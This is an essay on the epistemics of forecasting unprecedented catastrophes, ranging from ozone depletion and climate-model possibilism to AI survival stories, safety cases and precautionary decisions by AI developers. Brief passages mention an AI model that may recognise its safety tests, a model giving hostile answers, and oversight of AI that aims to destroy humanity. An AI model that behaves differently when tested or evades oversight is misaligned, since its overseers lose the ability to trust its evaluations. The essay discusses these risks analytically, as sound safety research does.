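In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. They warned that the chlorine would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out almost completely. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

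Simple scoring would be unfair to Molina and Rowland's supporters. A forecaster in 1975 might have given a 90% chance of severe worldwide ozone loss by 2065 if CFC production kept growing, and 5% if governments stopped it. If she thought both equally likely, her overall forecast would have been 47.5%. A sceptic who thought CFCs harmless might have said 5%. If the ozone layer keeps recovering, her Brier score would be about 0.45 and his 0.005 (lower is better), even though she was the one who was right about the chemistry. Nobody can score her 90% forecast, because CFC production did not keep growing.

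To judge the warning about CFCs fairly, scientists had to test its parts. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found high levels of a reactive form of chlorine where ozone was low. After CFC production fell, chlorine in the stratosphere also declined and ozone loss eased. A team led by Paul Newman at NASA later simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That result depends on a model, but scientists had been able to check the model's chemistry against observed ozone loss.

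The same evidence showed that the warning was incomplete, because nobody had predicted the hole over Antarctica. The early calculations left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, so they implied a slower and more even ozone loss.

The chemists could check all this because the damage had begun before governments acted and was still small enough to reverse. If people heed a warning of extinction in time, there may be no partial damage to examine, and the case for the warning will rest on whatever evidence supported it at the start.

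Forecasters can at least say how they assume people will respond to the risk. Beard and colleagues generally interpret published estimates as assuming that people will keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the author was writing, but few authors say so. This assumption matters because, as one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, if we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for the Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to look for asteroids.

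## Whether to state conclusions as probabilities or as possibilities

Some philosophers think that forecasters with little evidence should not give a probability. Instead of putting the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, a forecaster could say only that extinction is possible, or that nobody has ruled it out. This is a possibilistic claim, meaning a claim that an outcome is or is not compatible with what people know. Most of the debate about such claims concerns climate models, but the same questions arise for any unprecedented event.

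### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the underlying distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in 1921. In his terms, people face risk when they know the odds, as roulette players do, and uncertainty when they do not. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, explains that the odds may be unknown because nobody has access to them or because they are not defined.

A probability alone may not show how much evidence supports it. In *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, Lawson (2026) compares a statistician who has plenty of evidence about a coin, having flipped it a hundred times, with a pundit who has no evidence about a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both give a probability of 50%, the statistician for the coin landing heads and the pundit for one team winning.

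Bayesians can answer that the two people will react differently to new results. Suppose the coin landed heads 50 times in the hundred flips and then lands heads ten times in a row. By Laplace's rule, the probability of heads on the next flip rises only to about 54%. If one of the obscure teams wins the first ten matches, its probability of winning the next rises to about 92%. But someone who hears only "50%" cannot tell which kind of forecast it is, and a one-time event will never produce a run of results to reveal it.

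### Finding the worst case

People who cannot calculate probabilities often plan for the worst case instead, so they have to decide which outcomes are possible. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that the usual ways of deciding lead to a dilemma. If an outcome counts as possible only after scientists have shown it to be compatible with what they know, the worst case will leave out every disaster that nobody has studied. If every outcome counts as possible until scientists rule it out, the worst case will be the most extreme disaster that someone has imagined and nobody has ruled out.

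Betz proposes sorting outcomes into three groups: those that scientists have shown to be possible, those they have shown to be impossible, and those they have neither shown to be possible nor excluded. He calls the first two groups "verified" and "falsified" possibilities. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) explains that verifying a possibility means showing that an outcome is consistent with existing knowledge, not that it will happen.

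Forecasts of sea level in 2100 illustrate the scheme. In its fifth report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that, if emissions stayed very high, the sea would probably rise 0.52 to 0.98 metres. Scientists can explain how rises of this size would happen, so these belong in the first group. A rise of 100 metres is impossible, because there is not enough ice on land. A rise of several metres might happen if tall ice cliffs in Antarctica collapsed under their own weight, but Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, describes the evidence for this as limited and conflicting. A planner who asks for the worst case should therefore hear two answers: roughly a metre, which scientists have shown to be possible, and several metres, which they have not ruled out. Betz admits that this makes it harder to apply the standard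 rules for making decisions.

Showing that an outcome is possible can also be hard. Climate models include assumptions that scientists know to be false, so a model may produce a result that could not occur in the real climate. Betz therefore does not assume that every simulated outcome is possible.

### Katzav's case against probabilities

Joel Katzav, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, thinks that the results of the most advanced climate models usually support only possibilities, some more remote than others. He argues mainly from what the models' successes and failures show. To work out how much a known error affects a forecast, scientists need to calculate how one part of the climate influences another, and their main tools for this are the models themselves.

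One of Katzav's examples is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Climate models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse only if modellers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. The error clearly mattered, but nobody had a well-supported way to calculate how much it should change forecasts for this century. The models' success at reproducing the global temperature record did not help, because it provided little evidence about these currents.

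Scientists often treat agreement between models as a sign that a prediction is likely. Katzav objects that the models may agree because they share assumptions. He prefers possibility theory, a formal system that gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Probabilities of separate outcomes add up, but degrees of possibility follow a different rule:

possibility of (A or B) = the larger of the possibilities of A and B

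If one model shows that an outcome is fully possible and nineteen others agree, the outcome is still just fully possible.

Katzav also thinks that a low probability misdescribes outcomes that people know almost nothing about. A supervolcano is unlikely to erupt by 2100, because such eruptions are rare. Someone might give an equally low probability to a large sea-level rise from collapsing ice cliffs, but scientists do not yet know whether the climate system can produce one. In Katzav's scheme, the eruption is a real but remote possibility, while the sea-level rise is at most partly possible. The sea-level rise deserves research, but it is unclear whether planners should act on it.

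Katzav counts an outcome as possible only if nobody knows it to be false and something like the known circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. The first condition is not enough on its own. A six-year-old, he points out, cannot rule out that the child next door hacks into an offline computer game at night while the computer is switched off. He thinks that in the 1970s and 1980s, specific predictions of how long greenhouse gases would delay the next ice age did not meet this standard, because the models were far too simple. Better models later showed that such a delay was possible.

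Katzav's standard keeps fantasies out of the discussion, but it can also keep out real dangers until scientists understand them. Greenhouse gases could delay an ice age even before models were good enough to show it. Extinction by superintelligent AI might likewise fail the test because nobody has a well-established theory of how such a machine would behave. That failure would reflect the limits of current science and would not be a reason to feel safe.

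### Dethier's defence and Katzav's answer

Dethier (2023) argues in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* that climate models support probabilities in at least some cases. All scientific models contain false assumptions, but many are still informative. Astronomers can calculate how fast planets move by treating each one as a single point, even though this gets the planets' densities badly wrong. Climate models have predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature well for decades, so a person with no firm opinion about that relation should move towards the models' results.

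His best argument comes from attribution studies, in which scientists work out how much of the past warming people have caused. Each influence on the climate has its own pattern, or "fingerprint". For example, the planet as a whole is warming while the upper atmosphere is cooling, and some causes of warming fit this pattern better than others. Scientists use climate models to calculate the fingerprints and then find the mixture that best matches the measurements:

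observed change = β₁ × fingerprint 1 + β₂ × fingerprint 2 + … + natural variability

In Dethier's simplified version of fingerprinting, a value of 0.95 for greenhouse gases means that they caused 95% of the warming. If models could show only what is possible, their fingerprints would be merely possible too, and scientists could conclude only that people might have caused the warming. But the IPCC considers some findings about the causes of warming unequivocal.

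Dethier also argues that possibilists are more likely to miss extreme outcomes. If models were a random sample centred on the truth, a collection would need fourteen of them to have an even chance of including a result whose true probability was 5%. For many years, real collections of models contained even fewer extreme results than a random sample would. Someone who counts only the models' results as possible will therefore overlook some extremes. Using probabilities allows a forecaster to correct for the shortage by widening the distribution.

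Katzav replies that he objects to false assumptions only because scientists usually cannot tell how much a particular error matters to a forecast. He adds that being the best method available does not make a method good enough for important policy. Widening the distribution as Dethier suggests works only if the truth resembles one more model from the same collection, and it does not if all the models underestimate how easily the Atlantic circulation could collapse. Possibilists can also look beyond the models for extreme outcomes, as in the ice-cliff example.

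Katzav's reply addresses forecasts but does not answer the argument from attribution studies. That argument is a good reason to reject any general rule that models show only possibilities. But the successes Dethier cites mostly concern global temperature, which scientists have measured for more than a century, and they do not justify a probability for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Forecasts of unprecedented events are usually more like forecasts of that collapse, because nobody has been able to check whether a given method's probabilities are reliable.

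### Giving a range of probabilities

A forecaster can also give a range, such as 1% to 10%. In this approach, called imprecise probability, a person considers a set of probabilities and updates each one by Bayes' rule. Dethier counts this approach as a version of his view.

If the engineer who found seepage at a dam had started with every prior from 1% to 50% instead of a single figure, her range after the inspection would be 4% to 80%. This one piece of evidence would have widened her range and left her less able to give a single figure, although several more findings of the same strength would narrow the range again.

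The method fails if her set starts with every probability between 0 and 100%. The set will still contain all of them after any finite amount of evidence, because some prior is always small enough to outweigh the evidence. To learn anything, she has to limit the range at the start, and for an unprecedented event the choice of limits can be as arbitrary as the choice of a single prior.

Some researchers combine ranges with possibility theory by treating an outcome's degree of possibility as the highest probability it could have. Le Cozannet and colleagues did this for sea level in 2017. They called a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres fully possible and gave every other rise a possibility of 0.34 or less, because the IPCC had given that range a probability of at least 66%. Katzav objects that this reintroduces the IPCC's disputed 66%. The method also treats an outcome that might have a 34% chance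 as less than fully possible, although no sensible planner would ignore a 34% chance.

Possibilistic claims also have a weakness, because a forecaster who calls everything possible can never be wrong. Lawson, a weather forecasting researcher at Utah State University, suggests several scores for possibilistic forecasts, including one that addresses this. It scales the forecaster's degrees of possibility so that the highest is 1, then subtracts the average degree across all outcomes from the degree given to what happened. A forecaster who calls all six levels of storm risk fully possible scores 1 − 1, or 0. One who gives 1 to the correct level and 0 to the other five scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Such scores are useful for storms, because meteorologists can compare many forecasts with what happened, but we cannot use them to determine who is right about extinction.

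### The catch-all hypothesis

Every user of Bayes' rule has to allow for the catch-all hypothesis, which says that something nobody has thought of is true. If a forecaster has two hypotheses, the overall probability of the evidence has three parts:

P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + P(E | catch-all) × P(catch-all)

Nobody can supply P(E | catch-all), because it depends on what an explanation that nobody has described would lead us to expect.

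Suppose that muddy water appears below a dam. The engineers give a burst pipe a prior probability of 60% and eroding clay 20%, and they reserve the other 20% for causes they haven't thought of. Muddy water has a 10% chance of appearing if a pipe has burst and a 40% chance if the clay is eroding. If the causes they have missed would never produce muddy water, the probability that the clay is eroding is now 0.08/0.14, or about 57%. If those causes would always produce it, the probability is 0.08/0.34, or about 24%. The engineers can't narrow this range without knowing more about what they have missed, and the 20% they reserved was also a guess.

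Grossi cites the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who discussed the problem in 1970, to support the view that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all either a number or a range.

In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a response called open-minded Bayesianism. They leave the catch-all's probability unspecified and state conclusions on the condition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The engineers could then say that the probability of eroding clay is 57% if the cause is one of the two they have thought of. They could also say that the odds favour clay over a burst pipe by four to three, whatever the catch-all's probability. If somebody later thinks of a third explanation, the engineers can take its prior from the catch-all's share and check how well it fits the evidence they already have.

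Stating a conclusion conditionally is honest, but it leaves out how likely the condition is to hold. That may not matter much when explaining muddy water at a dam, because engineers have investigated many dams and know the usual causes. For a technology that does not exist yet, the missing hypotheses might account for most of the uncertainty.

Possibilists have a similar difficulty. Katzav gives a version of Bayes' rule that needs no prior:

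possibility of H given E = (possibility of E if H is true) / (possibility of E if H is false), or 1 if that is smaller

But H could be false because the catch-all is true. If the engineers accept that some unknown cause could easily have produced the muddy water, the bottom of the fraction is 1. Evidence can then make H less possible, but it can't establish H, because the alternatives always remain fully possible. Like Popper, the engineers could count failures against a hypothesis but not successes in its favour.

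### Four ways humanity might survive AI

The catch-all can change a forecast of catastrophe a great deal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk from AI by listing four ways that humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so powerful.
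- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They also count a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives as destruction. To calculate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

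Small disagreements about the layers produce large disagreements about the result. Someone who gives each layer a 60% chance of working gets a 2.6% chance that they all fail, while someone who gives each layer 40% gets 13%. Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist gives each layer 90% and gets 0.01%, while their pessimist gives each 10% and gets about 66%.

Grossi objects that 50% is the wrong figure for oversight, even for someone who has no opinion about any of the layers. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably need other AI systems to control it, and those systems will have to be aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success comes from methods that use aligned AI, then oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The chance of destruction rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Some other methods of oversight might depend on a ban. If a third of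 oversight's chance comes from methods that need alignment, a third from methods that need a ban, and a third from methods that need neither, the chance of destruction is about 10.4%.

The formula already allows for dependence, since it uses the chance that oversight works after the other layers have failed. Grossi argues that people who fill in 50% have not thought about what that condition involves. But if the first three layers stay at 50%, even a complete failure of oversight would raise the chance of destruction only to 12.5%.

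Unknown ways to survive can make a bigger difference. Adding a single catch-all layer with a 50% chance of working halves the chance of destruction to about 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction falls to 0.5⁸, or about 0.39%.

| Assumption | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four layers at 50% each | 6.25% |
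| Some oversight needs alignment | 9.4% |
| Some oversight needs alignment and some needs a ban | 10.4% |
| One unknown way to survive, at 50% | 3.1% |
| Four unknown ways to survive, at 50% each | 0.39% |

The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, even though every row is based on the same information about AI. The rows differ only in how someone divided up the possibilities before giving each one 50%.

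Starting with a list of dangers instead of protections would change the answer even more. Suppose someone names four ways that AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 50% chance of doing so if the earlier ones have not. The chance of destruction is then 93.75%. Adding unknown dangers would raise that chance, just as adding unknown protections lowers it. Giving every possibility an equal chance is therefore not a neutral way to express ignorance.

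### What such figures can still tell us

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a similar objection about missing ways to survive, and Cappelen and colleagues, in their *Responses to Critics*, agree that in principle their method gives only an upper bound. But they think their four stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter might have missed another reason for staying away, but probably has not missed much.

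The comparison is weak because we know from long experience why people miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. Dung had already suggested a survival story that did not fit neatly into their list, in which aligned AIs keep misaligned ones in check, and they said they were happy to include it as a fifth. If it had a 50% chance of working when the other four had failed, it would halve the estimate. The 6.25% is also an upper bound only if the chances given to the four layers are right, and Grossi's point about oversight suggests that one of those chances may be too optimistic.

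Probabilists can answer that the 50% figures were only an illustration, and that people should replace them with estimates based on evidence about each layer. Tests of whether safety methods still work on more capable models, for example, provide evidence about alignment and oversight. Writing the numbers down also makes mistakes easier to find. Because there was a figure for oversight to examine, Grossi could show that it didn't account for oversight's dependence on alignment. A forecaster who says only that destruction is possible could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

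Possibilists also lose information when they rank outcomes by remoteness without numbers. "Possible but remote" could describe a chance of one in fifty or one in fifty million, and people deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which. Katzav could reply that if nobody knows which, giving a number would only hide that fact. He would be right about the 6.25%, but a range with a statement of what it leaves out would hide much less.

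The model is more useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent than for producing an estimate. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, and that the chance of destruction is no higher than 5%. Cappelen and colleagues point out that this person must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful, since 0.2 × 0.25 is 0.05. If the person is less confident but keeps the 5% figure, they must expect something outside the list to save humanity, and others can ask what it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all such probabilities, but they could accept this calculation because it does not require anyone to believe that the 80% is correct.

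## Deciding when the kinds of evidence disagree

The dam engineers' clay samples all slipped in the laboratory, which raised the probability of a slide from 10% to about 69%. Suppose they now run a computer model of the whole dam, and the simulated dam holds. If that result is five times as probable when the clay is sound as when it is not, and the two results are independent, the probability falls to about 31%. The engineers cannot decide whether to fill the reservoir from that probability alone.

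### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without considering how serious a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence when checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than when checking that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they started the atomic pile in Chicago. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

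Suppose that a collapse would cost $1 billion, and that the engineers could prevent it by spending $10 million to strengthen the dam first.

| Decision | Cost if the clay would slide | Cost if the clay is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the reservoir now | $1 billion (missed catastrophe) | Nothing |
| Strengthen the dam first | $10 million | $10 million (false alarm) |

The expected cost of filling the reservoir now is $1 billion multiplied by the probability that the clay would slide. That is less than the $10 million cost of strengthening the dam only if the probability is below 1%, so at 31% the engineers should strengthen it. To lower the probability from 31% to 1%, they would need further evidence that favoured sound clay by 44 to one. If a collapse would only flood some empty fields and cost $20 million, the limit would be 50%, and they could fill the reservoir without more evidence.

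Sagan held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other predictions. But in this example the reassuring claim needs the stronger evidence, because acting on a false warning would do much less harm than ignoring a true one. Sagan's rule makes more sense for warnings that would lead people to do something very expensive or dangerous.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 31% and let other people weigh the consequences, which keeps the scientists' values out of the science. Jeffrey added that scientists cannot foresee every use of their results, so they could not choose one right standard of evidence.

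Rudner had already considered this reply. By his argument, engineers who report 31% have to accept that the figure is right, and therefore that their claims about the tests' reliability are good enough. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed in 2000 that scientists already make such choices when they classify their data. In the 1970s researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted the tumours in their livers. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different counts, because some of the growths were borderline. Counting borderline growths as tumours makes a false alarm more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger.

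Gregor Betz, who proposed sorting outcomes into verified and falsified possibilities, thinks scientists can avoid these choices by hedging. For example, the pathologists could publish both counts. That works for one or two choices, but a study with twenty two-way choices has more than a million combinations. Douglas also answers much of the worry behind the objection by holding that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but are never evidence themselves. The engineers may demand more tests because a collapse would be terrible, but wanting the clay to be sound gives them no reason to conclude that it is.

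### Combining evidence that agrees or conflicts

Two pieces of evidence sometimes seem to conflict because they concern different steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish four steps and argue that each needs its own evidence: the first failure, its spread, the failure of the safeguards that should have stopped it, and the loss of any chance to recover. The hostile answers from Betley's model concern the first step, while the fact that people live scattered across the planet concerns the last. The hostile answers are therefore not evidence that AI could kill everyone, nor is the scattered population evidence that AI will behave well.

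Several arguments about the same step are stronger together if they would fail for different reasons, as the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider would. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. If both rely on an assumption that has an 8% chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed rises to just over 8%, and testing that assumption would help more than adding a third argument that relies on it.

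Arguments that contradict each other cannot both be sound. Suppose that a safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, that a warning has a 10% chance, and that we then notice that they contradict each other. Three possibilities remain:

- Only the warning is flawed: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099
- Only the safety argument is flawed: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- Both are flawed: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Dividing each number by their total, 0.109, gives probabilities of about 91%, 8% and 1%, so the safety argument is much more likely to be the sound one. But if a sound warning means that the disaster will happen, the chance of disaster is at least 8%. Considering only the more reliable argument would therefore be a mistake, because 8% is far above the engineers' limit of 1%.

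### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to work out how AI developers could do the same. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Many engineers also list the doubts that could defeat each argument.

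One of Lee and colleagues' examples concerns an updated language model. People have safely used two earlier versions for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on the same safety tests, so the developer infers that it is safe too. With some doubts added, the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version is safe for the same uses |
| Argument | Similar versions should behave similarly |
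| Evidence | More than a year of safe use, and equal or better test scores |
| Doubts | The new version may have new abilities or recognise the tests, and a year may be too short to reveal rare failures |

In Lee and colleagues' second example, a developer infers that a new model is safe because it scores at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini. They use both examples to illustrate inductive reasoning, and they caution that such reasoning depends on how well the tests represent real use and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

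Both inferences are weak when the danger comes from new abilities. On Norton's view, the first inference needs some fact that makes the old versions a good guide to the new one. But developers release a new version because it can do things the old ones could not, and a model that could not break into a bank's computers gives little evidence about one that can. Small changes can also add up. If the tests cannot detect a 10% rise in the failure rate, ten updates could each raise it by that much and still pass as "no worse than the last", although the tenth would fail about 2.6 times as often as the original. The second inference also assumes that ChatGPT and Gemini are safe enough. Lee and colleagues found that authors who rely on such comparisons often do not say whether anyone has shown the other system to be safe.

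A long record of safe use misled the people who prepared an earlier safety case, for a British military patrol aircraft called the Nimrod. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed dangers that a careful search would have found.

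Lee and colleagues also report that many AI safety cases omit whether their pieces of evidence are independent, so a reader cannot tell whether five favourable tests provide five times as much evidence as one or hardly any more. At most about a tenth of the studies connected safety claims to monitoring after release, even though developers keep changing their models.

A safety case is useful when evidence conflicts because its writers have to put each doubt beside the argument it could undermine. A reader can then see that testing a system's new abilities might resolve a doubt about them, while a year of safe use does not. But the company that wants to release the system usually writes the safety case, so someone else has to look for the doubts it left out.

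### Stronger evidence for irreversible harm

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that evidence of safety should be stronger when a possible failure is more severe and irreversible. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Navaie does not set a numerical target like civil aviation's one failure in a billion hours, because nobody has the accident records or the complete list of possible failures needed to calculate one for AI. Instead, Navaie says researchers who claim to have reduced a catastrophic risk should have another team try to break their result.

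Navaie examined ten papers to see how often AI alignment researchers already do this. Four papers covered training with human feedback, three covered attempts to make models misbehave, and three covered models' inner workings and robustness. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations, but only four reported worst-case results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its central claim.

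The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8%, by Navaie's calculation with 95% confidence. Navaie also scored the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study with two readers is under way. A new paper can hardly cite a replication that other researchers have not had time to do, so the result shows only that these researchers published before anyone outside had checked their main claims. Others may have checked them later. Anyone using a new paper to decide whether to release a model still needs to know that the paper's central claim may be unchecked.

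### Precaution and the burden of proof

People who favour precaution think developers should have to show that a technology that may be dangerous is safe before using it. Navaie quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Others think governments should not restrict a technology until someone shows it is dangerous.

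The best argument for precaution is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and a year's delay would mean a loss of 10. Going ahead at once has an expected loss of 20. If a year of research would reveal a real danger 80% of the time, and people could then avoid it with negligible loss, the expected loss from waiting is 10 for the delay plus 0.2 × 20 for dangers the research misses, or 14 in total. Waiting is therefore better, even though the technology is 98% likely to be harmless.

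By the same calculation, if the research would reveal a real danger only 30% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 10 + 0.7 × 20, or 24, and it would be better to go ahead. A delay only postpones the risk if nobody learns anything or improves any safeguard in the meantime.

People who oppose basing policy on unproven dangers can point out that precautions also kill people. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed many of its nuclear plants early. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the added pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict rule against taking risks gives no guidance, because it forbids both the nuclear plant and whatever would replace it.

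If we treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a forecast that gives it a one in a trillion chance could justify any precaution. Frightening stories would then have the power that Tetlock and colleagues warned about. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger from AI seriously, acknowledge that many proposed scenarios depend on abilities no AI has yet shown or on conditions that may never arise. We can reasonably ask for a plausible mechanism, and some evidence about its steps, before taking burdensome precautions.

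If people take "burden of proof" literally, whichever side bears it will lose. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI is safe, because, as Navaie accepts, no finite set of tests covers everything users might ask it to do, nor can anyone prove beforehand that it would kill everyone. It is more useful to ask how probable the danger must be to justify a particular precaution, and how soon people could reverse the precaution if it turned out to be a mistake. A short delay to fix a known weakness needs much less evidence than a permanent worldwide ban.

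Competition makes even a short delay harder to judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had promised to stop training models past a certain threshold unless it could be certain they would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and one executive said promises by a single company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

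This argument could be true, but any company in a race could use it to excuse any risk, and each could cite the others. It also concerns only what one company should do alone. Anthropic still recommends requiring every leading developer to make a strong argument for safety, preferably with outsiders judging whether it is strong enough.

### Acting on an expected acceleration

In November 2026 Anthropic made a safety decision because of a prediction. Its policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective each year, a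 year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

The observed evidence was close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of that report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR later estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

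On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

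Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for clearer observations. Test scores reflect how fast research was moving when the tested models were built, so they always lag behind the current pace. In the same series of filings, the company admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and publish reports for outside review. If the expected acceleration never comes, the company will have spent money on useful protections too early, but if it waits and the acceleration does come, the protections will be late. By Rudner's reasoning, a moderately probable forecast is enough to justify measures like these, though it might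 not justify stopping all training.

However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. According to Zinner, METR could not publish material that included Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because the company removed confidential information that might help other developers. Popper's demand that people state beforehand what would refute a claim is hard to meet in secret. But Navaie suggests that vetted outsiders could examine confidential evidence, or that a developer could announce that it is withholding something and release it later. Anthropic could give its forecasts to an outside body now and let everyone compare them with the results in a year or two.

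The threshold also measures the speed of research, not the chance of a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, and note that the gap can widen while the existing safeguards remain adequate. Faster research is a reason to recheck the safeguards, but it does not show that they have failed.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. A delay of this length needs relatively little evidence to justify it, because the company can resume training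 afterwards. Its value depends on how much security and alignment improve in that time.

### Why some warnings go unstudied

People weighing the available evidence can easily overlook evidence that nobody has looked for. Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, argues that scientific careers reward "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically examine ideas close to those they already accept, while the study of existential risk needs "hot" searches that jump to distant ideas. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, most people say 9, continuing the odd numbers. Someone searching more widely might notice that 11 also fits, if the rule is the number 1 followed by the odd primes.

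Scientists depend for funding, publication and jobs on colleagues who tend to favour familiar questions. Grant-makers often want to know a project's goals and likely results in advance, which are difficult to specify for exploratory work. Junior researchers have particular reason to be careful, because only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students get a permanent university post. Even considering a disreputable idea with an open mind can damage a scientist's reputation. The disease specialists who refused to let David Manheim quote them on a possible pandemic that kills a billion people feared such damage.

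Currie thinks cold searches work well when scientists already know roughly where the answer lies. But for existential risks, nobody has a complete list of the dangers, past cases are missing, and the systems involved affect one another in ways that no single discipline studies. Scientists who only refine familiar ideas might measure every known reaction in a hydrogen bomb more precisely and still overlook the reaction involving lithium-7.

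If Currie is right, a lack of published warnings is weak evidence of safety, because scientists would publish few warnings about an unfamiliar danger even if it were real. Agreement among experts may also be weaker evidence than it seems when they all learned the same assumptions and compete for approval from the same people. Currie describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which a community explored more of the options when its members could not all see one another's results. Keeping some research teams apart for a while could therefore make their evidence more independent and more varied.

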